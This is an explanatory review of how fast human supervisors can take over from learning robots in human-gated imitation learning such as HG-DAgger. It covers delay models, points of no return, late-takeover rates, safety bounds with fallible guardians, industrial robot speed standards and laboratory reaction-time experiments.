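# Human reaction time and timely takeover in supervised robot learning

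## Human gating and what it asks of the supervisor

Imitation learning trains a robot from examples of a task done well. A person drives the car, folds the shirt or guides the arm while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions. A statistical model then learns to reproduce the actions from the readings. The result is a policy, a rule that turns each observation into the next action. Human-gated robot learning adds a second stage, in which the partly trained policy (the learner) runs the robot while a person (the supervisor) watches. When the learner goes wrong, the supervisor takes control, gets the robot out of trouble and hands control back. The supervisor's commands during the takeover become new training examples.

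The supervisor is therefore both the robot's teacher and its safety system, and can fail in either role by reacting too slowly. Some of the evidence on whether people notice errors and act on them soon enough comes from robotics, but much of it comes from research on automated driving and attention.

### Why copying demonstrations is not enough

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits a policy to a fixed set of demonstrations. Those demonstrations cover only the situations that the demonstrator reached. A learner that steers slightly too far left reaches a position for which it has no example, errs again, and drifts further from the demonstrations.

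Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the demonstrator visits, and each step costs at most 1, then over T steps the learner's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. On some tasks the excess does grow with the square of T. With one error in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is 10 units of extra cost out of a possible 100.

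Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects expert labels in the states that the learner visits. It first trains a policy on demonstrations. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action they would have chosen. DAgger adds these state-action pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds, the expert may also control some steps, chosen at random with probability β, which shrinks from round to round.

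This improves the guarantee. If the learner errs with probability ε in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the task if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, and the extra cost in the example above is about 0.1u instead of 10. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u grows with T and the advantage over plain copying can vanish. The theory behind the whole family of methods therefore already includes a recoverability condition, but it doesn't address how fast a human supervisor can react.

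### The gate in HG-DAgger

DAgger is better suited to a computer program as the expert than to a person. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why. With β at zero, the person's commands never reach the robot, and people need to feel a machine respond to control it well. With β above zero, control switches between the person and the policy, which feels to the person like lag in the controls and may lead them to overcorrect. In both cases, a half-trained policy drives a real machine at least part of the time.

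HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) lets the supervisor decide when to take control, rather than leaving the choice to chance. The method robotics laboratories now use began with HG-DAgger.

Call the state of the robot and its surroundings x. The permitted set P contains the states that the supervisor judges to be safe. Nobody writes P down; during training it exists only in the supervisor's head. The gating rule is

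g(x) = 1 if x lies outside P, and g(x) = 0 if x lies inside it.

Write H(x) for the supervisor's action and L(o) for the learner's, where o is the part of x that the learner's sensors pick up. The action that the robot executes is

g(x) · H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · L(o).

Because g is always 0 or 1, either the learner or the supervisor has full control at any moment. The learner drives while x stays in P. When the supervisor sees that x has left P, the supervisor takes over, guides the robot back to a safe and stable region, and then returns control. Kelly and colleagues tried this in simulation and on a real car, and also used the moments of takeover to set a threshold on the learner's uncertainty.

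The computer records training data only while g(x) = 1, storing pairs of the learner's observation o and the supervisor's action H(x). These pairs join an initial set of ordinary demonstrations, and after each round of driving a new learner trains on all the data. Unlike DAgger, the method it extends, which obtains a label for every state the learner visits, HG-DAgger obtains no labels between the learner's first error and the takeover, so a slower supervisor leaves a longer stretch unlabelled.

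Under human gating, the supervisor alone decides when to take control and when to give it back, whereas under robot gating the machine decides. ThriftyDAgger, a robot-gated method described by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) in *Physical AI*, requests help in states that are novel (several copies of the policy disagree) or risky (the estimated chance of finishing the task is low). A robot-gated system can therefore alert a person who is doing something else, but only to the errors that its estimates catch. Under human gating, the supervisor gets no alert and has to notice every failure. Some designs have no gate at all. *BlenDAgger* (2026) presents a system that continuously mixes the person's corrections with the policy's actions.

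Some of the largest robot models are now trained partly with human takeovers. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used human-gated corrections in the reinforcement learning of a model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes running HG-DAgger online across a fleet of robots that stream corrections to a shared learner in the cloud. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots, using autonomous runs and optional human interventions.

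Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, used a multi-robot version of HG-DAgger to prepare policies for a fleet of up to 96 robots. They then stopped using human corrections, arguing that operators have to stay available to monitor and take control, and that this capacity is hard to expand along with the fleet. The system in *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates the gate by using a learned agent to time interventions, but it keeps human takeover as an external safety backstop, so the supervisor still has to react in time.

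### A rule that fires after the error

Under the gating rule, the expert does not intervene while x is inside P. Kelly and colleagues write that the learner, which they call the "novice", runs "until the expert observes that the novice has entered an unsafe region". The method therefore cannot keep the learner out of every unsafe region. At best, the expert brings the learner back before any damage occurs.

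A cautious supervisor can make leaving P harmless by drawing P small. The method's safety depends on the distance between the edge of P and the point of no return, the last moment at which a takeover can still prevent the failure. That point can come well before any contact. Kelly and colleagues remark, in a note on their risk maps, that some positions in free space already lie within a region of inevitable collision. A car on open road, for example, may be going too fast and be too close to avoid the obstacle ahead. The later account of HG-DAgger in *SOP* has the supervisor step in when the robot is about to fail, which would put the edge of P nearer to that point.

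Caution can also hurt learning. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) reports a simulated drawer-opening study in which an expert took over at one of six fixed steps, with the same amount of expert data in each condition. The trained policy succeeded in 42% of trials when the expert had taken over immediately and in 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. This is only one simulated task, but it suggests that taking over at the first opportunity is not the best way to teach a robot.

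The equations contain no delay. The supervisor takes control at the same step that the state x leaves P, as if seeing, deciding and moving took no time. Kelly and colleagues knew that this was an idealisation. They made the human expert responsible for safety during training, but added in a footnote that HG-DAgger is not suitable for domains where "the human expert cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations". They gave no figure for "quickly". The expert must also do both things, and a person who reacts fast may still fail to see the error. Because the method is now used on robot fleets, it is important to measure whether a given task meets this condition.

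Some evidence suggests that people do not gate in the way the rule describes. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They scored each state by its value, an estimate of the prospects of success from there. The quality of the learner's current action hardly differed between moments when people took over and moments when they did not, but takeovers followed stretches in which the value had levelled off or fallen. Their model of the supervisor therefore makes a takeover likely when the value has risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps.

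A supervisor who responds to stalled progress has to watch long enough to recognize the stall, so some of the delay comes from making the judgement, not from slow reflexes. It is unclear how far this applies to dangerous tasks. Waiting does little harm when the robot is simulated, but a person beside a moving car may well act as soon as something looks wrong.

Many current policies add to the wait by committing to a short sequence of actions at a time, called an action chunk. Yu and colleagues typically use chunks of 30 steps, which last about one second. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) points out that the robot may have carried out part of an unsuitable motion before the operator can see where it leads.

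### Harm averted and lesson taught

A slow takeover can prevent harm and still fail to teach the learner the right thing. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, there is no harm, but the resulting data teach the learner to avoid hitting trees and may not teach it to stay on the path. It is then likely to veer off and need rescuing again. Under the gating rule, the states where the robot began to veer fall in the unlabelled stretch.

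Zhu and colleagues also saw such delays occur naturally while their experts supervised simulated agents. Sometimes the expert did not react in time, or saw a slow mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. In other cases the expert took control too late to prevent a crash. Only these last cases are late takeovers in the strict sense, where the delay exceeds the time available. The rescue in front of the tree was delayed but not late, and that delay is enough to impair what the agent learns from it.

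In the reverse case, the failure occurs but the robot can still learn from a correction. *ALOE* (2026) describes a training process for handling a phone in which, after the policy fails or runs out of time, a person restores the scene to the state of failure and demonstrates the correction from there. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes going further back with a robot hand, returning the robot to an earlier point before the operator takes over so that the correction starts before the error has compounded. Rewinding in this way recovers the chance to teach the correction but does nothing about the harm, and it only works when someone can restore the scene, which rules out failures such as denting a car.

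### Stopping the robot and taking it over

A takeover, in which the supervisor assumes control and drives, also demands more than a stop. To stop a robot, a person has to notice that something is wrong and press a button. To take over, the person must also understand the situation well enough to steer out of it, using controls that may not match the robot's current posture. The robot-hand developers display the operator's pose next to the robot's so that the operator can align the two before takeover. Once the operator triggers the switch, the software avoids a jolt by blending from the robot's last hand command to the operator's live one over 2 seconds, during which the operator has only partial control of the fingers. Yu and colleagues discard the opening moments of every takeover from their training data because hesitation and abrupt adjustments are common there.

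Stopping is therefore quicker, and for some robots it is enough, but it is not always safe. Gao and colleagues list the three categories of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1: cutting the power at once, braking under control and then cutting the power, and braking under control with the power left on. Cutting the power may release a load the robot is holding, and a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall. They conclude that human takeover requires a bound on the handover delay, and that the robot needs a safe way to wait when the delay exceeds the remaining safety margin.

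A stop also supplies no corrective action, so under HG-DAgger's recording rule it adds nothing to the training data. *ALOE* separates intervention from demonstrations of recovery. When the robot is about to drop or damage the phone, the operator intervenes by remote control and the episode ends early. Demonstrations of how to recover from failures are collected separately, after a reset, without time pressure. The supervisor's reaction time matters much less in tasks that allow this separation than in tasks where the same movement must both prevent the failure and show the robot how to correct it.

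## How much time a takeover needs and how much there is

HG-DAgger's gate transfers control at the instant the robot leaves the permitted set. A real supervisor takes longer. The takeover delay, τ, runs from the first visible sign of an error to the moment the supervisor's command affects the robot, and it has four parts:

τ = perceiving + deciding + moving + link latency.

The time available, A, runs from the same visible sign to the point of no return. A takeover is late when τ exceeds A.

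### The parts of the delay

The first three parts come from Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*. They modelled a worker who has to hit an emergency stop when an industrial robot arm moves unexpectedly. Perceiving typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, and longer if the movement is hard to see or the worker is busy with something else. For the hand movement they used Fitts' law, an empirical rule in which the time grows with the logarithm of the distance to the target divided by the target's size:

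movement time = k · log₂(distance/size + 0.5), with k about 70 to 120 milliseconds.

With k at 100 milliseconds, a hand 30 cm from a 5 cm button needs about 0.27 s.

Helander and colleagues described the decision with signal detection theory. The worker sees a movement that could be safe or unsafe and presses the button if the evidence of danger passes a criterion. The criterion depends on how common unsafe movements are and how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. Pressure to keep a production line moving can push it too high. The worker can fail by responding too late or by wrongly deciding that there is no danger, and the total probability of failure in the model is the sum of the two. In a takeover, the second failure is equivalent to an infinite delay, because the person does not intervene.

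This model covers only stopping. In a takeover, the movement part takes longer because the operator also has to align the controls with the robot, and the system has to blend from the robot's commands to the operator's. For a remote supervisor, link latency adds delay twice, when the video travels to the supervisor and when the command travels back.

The time a supervisor takes to decide also varies with the error. Zhu and colleagues assume that the supervisor adds up the learner's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total passes a threshold α, which is low for a focused supervisor and high for a distracted one. One large error can pass the threshold at once, while small errors have to accumulate and may never reach it. If every step adds an error e and w · e is less than α, the model predicts no takeover however long the drift continues. A real supervisor would presumably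 notice eventually that the robot was in the wrong place, but the example shows why no single number can describe a person's delay.

### The point of no return

The point of no return has a formal counterpart in robotics, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that the region of these states grows with the stopping distance, and so with the square of the speed. At low speeds, the region is barely larger than the obstacle.

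LaValle adds that no practical method can accurately determine whether a state lies in the region. A supervisor has to judge it by eye. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (2018) treats the supervisor as acting on a mental model of the robot's dynamics and estimates that model from the person's interactions with the robots. If the mental model is too optimistic, the supervisor will take over too late, even with fast reflexes.

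Time to React, a measure described in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), is close to the time available for a takeover. It is the time left until the last moment at which any evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or steering, can still avoid the collision. For a takeover, the calculation should include only manoeuvres that the supervisor can perform with the controls provided. Recordings allow the same calculation afterwards. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) works backwards from a collision to the moment when it became unavoidable, and checks whether a warning came before then.

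### A gate that responds late

To put the delay into HG-DAgger's rule, replace g(x) at time t with g(x) at time t − τ. The robot then executes

g(x at t − τ) · H(x at t) + (1 − g(x at t − τ)) · L(o at t).

For τ seconds after the robot leaves the permitted set, the learner is still driving.

Let R be the set of states from which the supervisor, given control immediately, can still prevent the failure. Let F(x, τ) be the set of all states that the learner could reach within τ seconds of state x. If the robot leaves the permitted set at x, it may be anywhere in F(x, τ) when the takeover begins. The takeover is certain to be in time only if all of those states are in R. The supervisor therefore has to use a smaller permitted set:

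P(τ) = all states x for which F(x, τ) lies entirely inside R.

With no delay, P(τ) equals R. As the delay grows, the learner can reach more states, so P(τ) shrinks. If the delay is long enough, P(τ) is empty and no human gate can guarantee safety.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², both illustrative values. The table shows how far the car must still be from the wall when the supervisor decides that something is wrong, first if the learner holds its speed during the delay, and then if it might accelerate at 2 m/s².

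| Delay | Learner holds its speed | Learner might accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.6 m | 1.6 m |
| 1 s | 6.6 m | 9.1 m |
| 2 s | 11.6 m | 19.1 m |

Most of this margin comes from the supervisor's delay rather than from braking. A car moving at constant speed v covers vτ during the delay, then v²/2a while braking at rate a. The delay distance is larger when v is below 2aτ, which is 16 m/s (58 km/h) for a 1 s delay and these brakes. Driving slowly nearly removes the region of inevitable collision, but shrinks the margin for human delay only in proportion to the speed.

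Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, compute sets of this kind for shields, programs that replace a controller's unsafe actions with safe ones. They give each state a "controllability" value, the longest delay at which it remains safe. In a driving simulator, they tried delays of up to 1.5 s. With longer delays the shield braked earlier, and it prevented every collision in the intersection scenarios they tested. It also braked when no danger followed, sometimes switching on and off several times in one run. The shield is given a fixed worst-case delay and its controller's pending actions. A human supervisor has a harder job, with no guaranteed maximum delay and a need to guess what the learner will do next.

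A robot-gated system can calculate the margin itself if the location of the danger is known. Hickert, Li and Wu (2021), in *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, studied automated cars joining a highway under remote supervision. Their rule calls a supervisor as soon as the automated car and a human-driven car could both reach the merge point within a set time if each accelerated as hard as it could. They set that time at 5 to 8 s, which is how long people had needed to take control safely in at least one setting. The call doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error, but Hickert and colleagues say the system's safety is still subject to human fallibility.

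### Errors that show too late

A smaller permitted set helps only if the supervisor can tell when the robot has left it. Suppose a robot picks up a glass with a grip that is slightly too weak. The grip looks sound until the glass slips, and a fall from one metre takes 0.45 s. The point of no return came before the first visible sign, so the time available is negative and even an instant reaction would be too late. Weak and firm grips look alike, so the supervisor can exclude weak grips from the permitted set only by excluding every state in which the robot holds a glass. The practical options are to keep the robot from carrying glasses or to add a sensor that reveals the slip earlier.

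Errors of omission come close to this. When a learner fails to brake, nothing looks wrong until the moment when it would normally have started. If it normally brakes at rate n and the car can brake at most at rate a, the time between the missed braking and the last chance to stop is

A = (v/2) · (1/n − 1/a).

A learner's driving style can matter as much as the supervisor's reflexes, because it affects how much time the supervisor has to take over. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s². If the learner normally brakes at 3 m/s², the supervisor has 1.6 s between the point where the learner would normally start braking and the last point where full braking can still stop the vehicle in time. If the learner normally brakes at 6 m/s², the supervisor has 0.3 s, and could get more time only by taking over before the learner had done anything unusual.

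### A drifting car and a moving arm

In the original HG-DAgger experiment, Kelly and colleagues used lanes 3 m wide and counted a road departure when the car's centre of mass left the road. In one simulated test without a supervisor, they started the car at 4 to 5 m/s with a heading up to 15 degrees off.

Suppose the car is travelling at 5 m/s and leaves the centre of its lane with a constant heading error of 15 degrees that is visible from the start. It moves sideways at 5 · sin 15°, or about 1.3 m/s, so its centre covers the 1.5 m to the road edge in about 1.2 s. With an error of 5 degrees, it takes about 3.4 s.

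The last moment when a takeover can work comes slightly earlier, because the car needs room to straighten. If the supervisor can steer hard enough to produce 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration (an illustrative figure), a car at 15 degrees drifts another 0.28 m before it runs parallel to the road, which cuts the time available to 0.94 s. At 5 degrees, the time hardly changes.

The choice of which event counts as failure matters more. The vehicles in the experiment measured 4 m by 1.5 m. At 15 degrees, the front corner crosses the road edge after 0.2 s, and at 5 degrees after 1.3 s. If a wall ran along the edge instead of open ground, even a very alert supervisor could not prevent a scrape at 15 degrees.

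Robot arms move more slowly but often work close to things they can damage. Helander and colleagues report that the American robot safety standard of the time set a slow-speed limit of 0.25 m/s. At that speed, an arm moves about 8 cm in 0.31 s, roughly the time people in their pilot experiment needed to hit a stop button. It moves 50 cm in 2 s, the operator delay that the robot-learning system Sirius allows for. A gripper descending from 10 cm above a table reaches it in 0.4 s, so a person with a stop button might just prevent the impact, but someone who needs 2 s to take over would not. The arm would have to slow to 5 cm/s to move no more than 10 cm during a 2 s delay.

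### Why the average delay misleads

In the 15-degree example, the car's centre reaches the road edge after 1.16 s. A supervisor's average delay of 1.13 s is just under this, but the average doesn't show how often the delay is much longer.

Suppose the supervisor's delays follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow responses, with a median of 1 s and a log standard deviation of 0.5. Both values are illustrative. The mean is 1.13 s. The late share, meaning the proportion of errors for which the delay exceeds the time available, is

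late share = 1 − Φ(ln(A / median) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every error leaves 2 s, the late share is about 8%, or roughly 4 late takeovers in 50 errors, even though the mean delay is little more than half the time available. If the delays are independent, the chance of getting through all 50 without a late takeover is about 1%.

For the 15-degree drift, the car reaches the edge before the supervisor reacts in 38% of cases, and the share rises to 55% after counting the room the car needs to straighten. For the 5-degree drift, the share is under 1%.

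The late share depends more on the spread of the delays than on their centre. If the median stays at 1 s and the log standard deviation falls to 0.25, the late share at 2 s drops to 0.3%. If the log standard deviation rises to 0.8, the late share becomes 19%, although the mean is only 1.38 s, compared with 1.03 s in the first case. A mean reported without a spread is therefore little help in estimating how often supervisors will be late. The calculation behind the 14 cm/s arm speed recommended in Japan did allow for spread, using the mean stopping time plus two standard deviations, according to Helander and colleagues.

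The time available varies as well. If it has a median of 2 s and the same spread as the delay, and the two are independent, the late share doubles from 8% to 16%. They are probably not independent, though, because a fast movement may be easier to notice and also leave less time. If the supervisor never notices 5% of errors, counting those as late raises the original 8% to 13%.

### When errors become rarer

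Training should make the learner's errors less frequent, but it may also change how well people catch them. The number of late takeovers per hour is

errors per hour × late share.

With 50 errors an hour and a late share of 8.3%, about 4 takeovers an hour are late. If errors fall fivefold to 10 an hour, late takeovers become more frequent only if the late share rises more than fivefold, past 41%. In the lognormal example, that would require the supervisor's median delay to rise from 1 s to more than 1.8 s. If the late share was already above 20%, it cannot rise fivefold, so the drop in errors must reduce the number of late takeovers an hour.

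The late share could rise if supervisors pay less attention when they have little to do, or if the errors that remain after training are the ones that leave less time to take over. If the delays stayed the same but the time available on the remaining errors fell from 2 s to 1.1 s, the late share would also reach about 41%. A fivefold improvement can offset a considerable change in either attention or available time, but not necessarily in both at once.

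This assumes that the hours of supervision stay fixed. HG-DAgger's experiment instead collected a set number of expert labels, about 2,000 in most rounds. As errors become rarer, collecting the same number of labels takes more hours of driving. If each takeover still supplies about as many labels, each round contains about the same number of errors, so the number of late takeovers rises if a larger share of them are late. A laboratory that collects a set number of labels can therefore see more failures in each dataset while its hourly failure rate falls.

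### Safety bounds with an imperfect guardian

Several theorems limit how much harm a learner can do in training under a fallible guardian. The first is in Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. Their guardian has an expert policy and a switch. If the expert would choose the learner's action with a probability density of at least η, the switch lets the action through. Otherwise it substitutes the expert's action. They assume that in every state, the chance that the expert's own action leads to an unsafe state is at most ε. Let V be the expected number of unsafe steps, with a step k steps ahead counted at γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Then

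V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where K measures how many actions the switch accepts in its most permissive state. The 1 covers the expert's own mistakes. The 1/η covers unsafe actions that pass because the expert might have chosen them too, and the last term covers accepted actions that lead to states where the expert errs later.

The guarantee is loose. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, and illustrative values of ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 12, while V can be at most 100.

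It also depends on the switch checking every action before the robot executes it, which a person is too slow to do. Peng and colleagues mostly used a trained policy as the guardian, which is fast enough. Their 200,000 training steps took about 11 hours of driving, or 0.2 s a step, so a person who takes 1 s to react would let five actions through before rejecting any.

The assumption about the expert's errors has to hold in every state, but it fails in the last step before an unavoidable collision. Every action there is unsafe, so the expert's error rate is 1 however skilled the expert is. One could require the assumption to hold only in states that the guarded robot visits. That works if the guardian always acts while a collision can still be avoided, but a human guardian may not.

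Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person in the guardian's place and added a second error rate, κ. They assume that in every state, the chance that the person fails to intervene against an unsafe action is at most κ. Their proof leads to

V ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · (ε + κ + γεK/(1 − γ)).

The theorem as printed has ε² in the last term, but the preceding line of the proof gives ε. With ε = 0.001, κ = 0.01 and K = 1, the bound is 11 with ε and 1.1 with ε².

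This κ is the closest any of these theorems comes to representing a human lapse, but delay breaks the assumption. Li and colleagues' training ran at about 0.1 s a step, so a person with a delay of 1 s cannot reject anything the learner does in the ten steps after an error begins. This makes κ equal to 1 in any of those states where the learner acts unsafely, and the bound then exceeds 100, which is too large to be informative. Averaging κ over the states that the robot visits, which the proof permits, avoids this problem. With 50 errors an hour and 8% of takeovers late, the average κ is about 0.0001 a step and adds only 0.01 to the bound. But this average is just the rate of late takeovers, so someone has to measure that rate before the theorem can be used. Li and colleagues acknowledge, when they describe the learning algorithm, that interventions usually come some time after the faulty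 action, but the theorem does not include this lag.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, relax the demand for a skilled guardian. Their teacher estimates what it would lose by letting the learner act for one step and then resuming control itself, and it intervenes if the loss exceeds a threshold c. The expected safety cost during training is then at most

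teacher's cost + (1 − β)c/(w(1 − γ)) + (J − J_teacher)/w.

Here β is a weighted rate of intervention, w is the weight the teacher gives to safety, J is the total reward the learner and teacher earn together, and J_teacher is the total reward the teacher earns alone. The guarantee is weaker when the teacher's own cost is high. However, the bound grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than with its square, as in Peng and colleagues' theorem. When γ is 0.99, that factor is 100 instead of 10,000.

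The teacher in these experiments was again a policy that checks every step. Its rule is based on the loss from one more action by the learner. A person with a delay of ten steps would have to account for the next ten actions. If each wrong action can add at most u to the later cost, as in Ross and colleagues' analysis of DAgger, ten wrong actions can add up to 10u. Close to a point of no return, u is already the cost of the whole failure.

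A guarantee that covered human delay would need an upper limit on τ, like the fixed worst case in the shielding work. A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, so if a supervisor's delays are lognormal, late takeovers can at best be rare.

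## Laboratory experiments with people supervising robots

In laboratory experiments, people have taken from a quarter of a second to more than ten seconds to act on a robot's error. The short times come mostly from 1980s experiments in which a person had to stop an industrial arm that moved the wrong way. The long times come from recent studies in which a person watched a robot work and had to judge whether it was failing.

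### Stopping an arm that moves unexpectedly

Workers in the 1980s often programmed an industrial robot by standing beside it and steering it from point to point with a teach pendant, a hand-held control box. Pressing the wrong button could make the arm hit them. A Swedish study of 15 accidents with 270 robots found that pushing the wrong controls was a common cause.

Sugimoto and colleagues (1984) recreated this mistake in an experiment that Helander and colleagues describe. People pressed a pendant button to raise the arm, but the arm came towards them, as if they had pressed the button for "advance". On average, they stopped it 0.53 s after it began to move. A reaction time two standard deviations above the mean was 1.42 s, and an arm moving at 14 cm/s travels about 20 cm in that time. A worker's face may be 20 to 30 cm from the arm during programming, so the Japanese guidance recommended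 a limit of 14 cm/s.

The two accounts of this experiment differ on what participants had to do. Helander and colleagues write that participants pushed a stop button. In a longer report, *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations*, Helander and Karwan (1987) write that participants released a button they were already holding. If the longer report is right, the 0.53 s does not include reaching for a button, and pressing a separate stop button would have taken longer. The longer report lists eleven participants: seven male students, three women and one person described only as "aged".

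Response times with a mean of 0.53 s and a standard deviation of 0.445 s cannot be normally distributed, because 12% of the responses would then come before the arm had moved. A lognormal curve with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 0.41 s and a log standard deviation of 0.73, compared with the 0.5 assumed in the earlier calculations of late takeovers. On that curve, about 4% of responses take longer than 1.42 s. About 18% take longer than 0.8 s, the time an arm moving at 25 cm/s needs to cover 20 cm, and would be too slow to stop it. Some of the spread may reflect differences between a few people of different ages, rather than lapses that anyone might have.

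Helander and colleagues ran a pilot experiment with nine men aged 20 to 60. In each run, an arm moved back and forth to a target position 20 to 30 times. On three of those movements, chosen at random, the arm went past the target, and the man had to hit a palm button.

| Arm speed | Mean reaction time | Mean overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm/s | 0.40 s | 6 cm |
| 25 cm/s | 0.31 s | about 7.5 cm |
| 45 cm/s | 0.25 s | 10.9 cm |

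When the arm moved three times as fast, the overrun less than doubled, because the men reacted sooner to the faster arm. The three overrun distances are each close to 3.5 cm plus the distance the arm covers in 0.16 s. This would make sense if people noticed an overrun only once it reached a certain size, which happens sooner with a fast arm.

However, 0.16 s is very little time to decide and press a button, so the men were probably anticipating. They had practised on two overruns and knew exactly where the arm should turn back. An arm that is about to overrun may also fail to slow down as it nears the target, in which case the first visible sign came before timing began.

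Helander and colleagues do not report the spread of their results or how many overruns were missed. If each man did one run at every speed, the experiment contained 108 overruns. Even if the men missed none of them, the true miss rate could still be nearly 3%, which would matter to someone supervising a robot all day.

Reaching for the button takes only a small part of the total time. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), twelve men rested three fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot repeat a task. When the robot moved erratically, they lifted their hand and hit an emergency stop on a mock pendant. Timing started when the hand left the pad, so it excluded the time spent noticing the movement and deciding to respond.

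Collins tried ten button positions and two sizes. Mean reach times ranged from 0.110 s for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 s for a half-inch button on its left side. An arm moving at 25 cm/s travels 1.5 cm in the 0.059 s between those times.

Working conditions affect how soon people notice an unexpected robot movement. In Beauchamp's *A study of human performance in the event of an unexpected robot* (1989), five students and four industrial workers monitored a robot arm while doing another task. The arm travelled further before they responded if it moved faster, if the other task was more demanding, or if the movement began at the edge of their view. It also travelled further in dim light of 10 lux, but above 100 lux extra light made no difference.

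Based on these results, Beauchamp recommended a limit of 17 cm/s for work near a robot without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the machine when the person lets go. At 17 cm/s an arm takes 1.2 s to cover 20 cm, 0.4 s longer than at 25 cm/s. Because participants had a competing task, this experiment resembles everyday supervision more closely than the other stopping experiments do.

Slowing the robot helps less if people respond by standing closer to it. Helander and Karwan describe an experiment in which Nagamachi asked people to stand as close as they thought safe to an approaching robot arm. The median distance was 19.5 cm when the arm moved at 46 cm/s, but only 1.3 cm at 14 cm/s. The slower arm covers 1.3 cm in less than 0.1 s, so nobody could have stopped it in time. Helander and Karwan caution that the subjects were students in a university laboratory, who might have judged the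 danger differently at work.

### The reduced-speed rule and the enabling switch

The 25 cm/s limit in the American and international standards did not come from an experiment of this kind. Helander and Karwan call it "clearly arbitrary" and say that members of the standards committees recognised this. The limit remains in ISO 10218-2:2025, the current international standard for industrial robot applications. Every installation must have a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 mm/s or less, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. The European Union listed the standard as harmonised with its machinery law on 7 September 2026. The United States has had a matching national standard since 29 October 2025, according to ANSI, the American standards institute.

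The limit protects people who have to work inside the robot's fenced area, for example to program it. According to DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German accident insurers to the previous edition, the gates may be open in manual reduced-speed mode, but the robot's tool mount may move at no more than 250 mm/s. The robot also moves only while the person holds down both an enabling switch and a separate button for the movement. DGUV advises an even lower speed where the arm could crush someone.

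The enabling switch has three positions, and the robot can move only while the person holds it in the middle one. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing hard, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Easing the grip after a hard squeeze does not switch the robot back on. Older two-position switches stop the robot only on release.

The 2025 edition tightens the speed rule. The previous edition let designers rely on the enabling switch alone, without safety-rated speed monitoring. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the automation company's safety specialists before the standard was published, says that the revision requires safe speed monitoring in this mode for Class II robots, which are all but the weakest. The standard still includes the enabling switch, but an installation needs one only in certain circumstances.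 In those cases, according to IBF Solutions, the intended result is a protective stop.

An enabling switch removes the reach that Collins measured, because the person's hand is already on the control. It doesn't help them notice the error, and it can only stop the robot, not correct its movement.

The 250 mm/s speed limit may not apply to a learning robot, because it is a limit for manual mode. ANSI notes that the 2025 edition has separate requirements for automatic operation. According to DGUV, the earlier edition requires working safeguards around the robot in automatic mode but sets no 250 mm/s limit. A robot acting on its own policy resembles automatic operation more than manual programming, so its supervisor may be watching an arm that moves much faster than 250 mm/s.

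### Judging whether a robot is about to fail

In the stopping experiments, any departure from a familiar movement was an error, but someone supervising a robot that is learning has to decide whether an unfamiliar movement will end badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, with 60 people and a real robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could take hold of the arm and guide it at any time.

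The participants believed that the robot was learning from their corrections and that each success would earn them extra pay, but the arm followed planned paths. Without intervention, it would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half the participants and in 75% for the others. Half of the planned failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest on the surface near the correct hole.

Wang and colleagues also varied how easy it was to tell where the movement was heading. One group of participants saw short, efficient paths. Another saw "legible" paths, which exaggerate the movement so that the target becomes clear early, and a third saw paths that first headed towards the wrong places.

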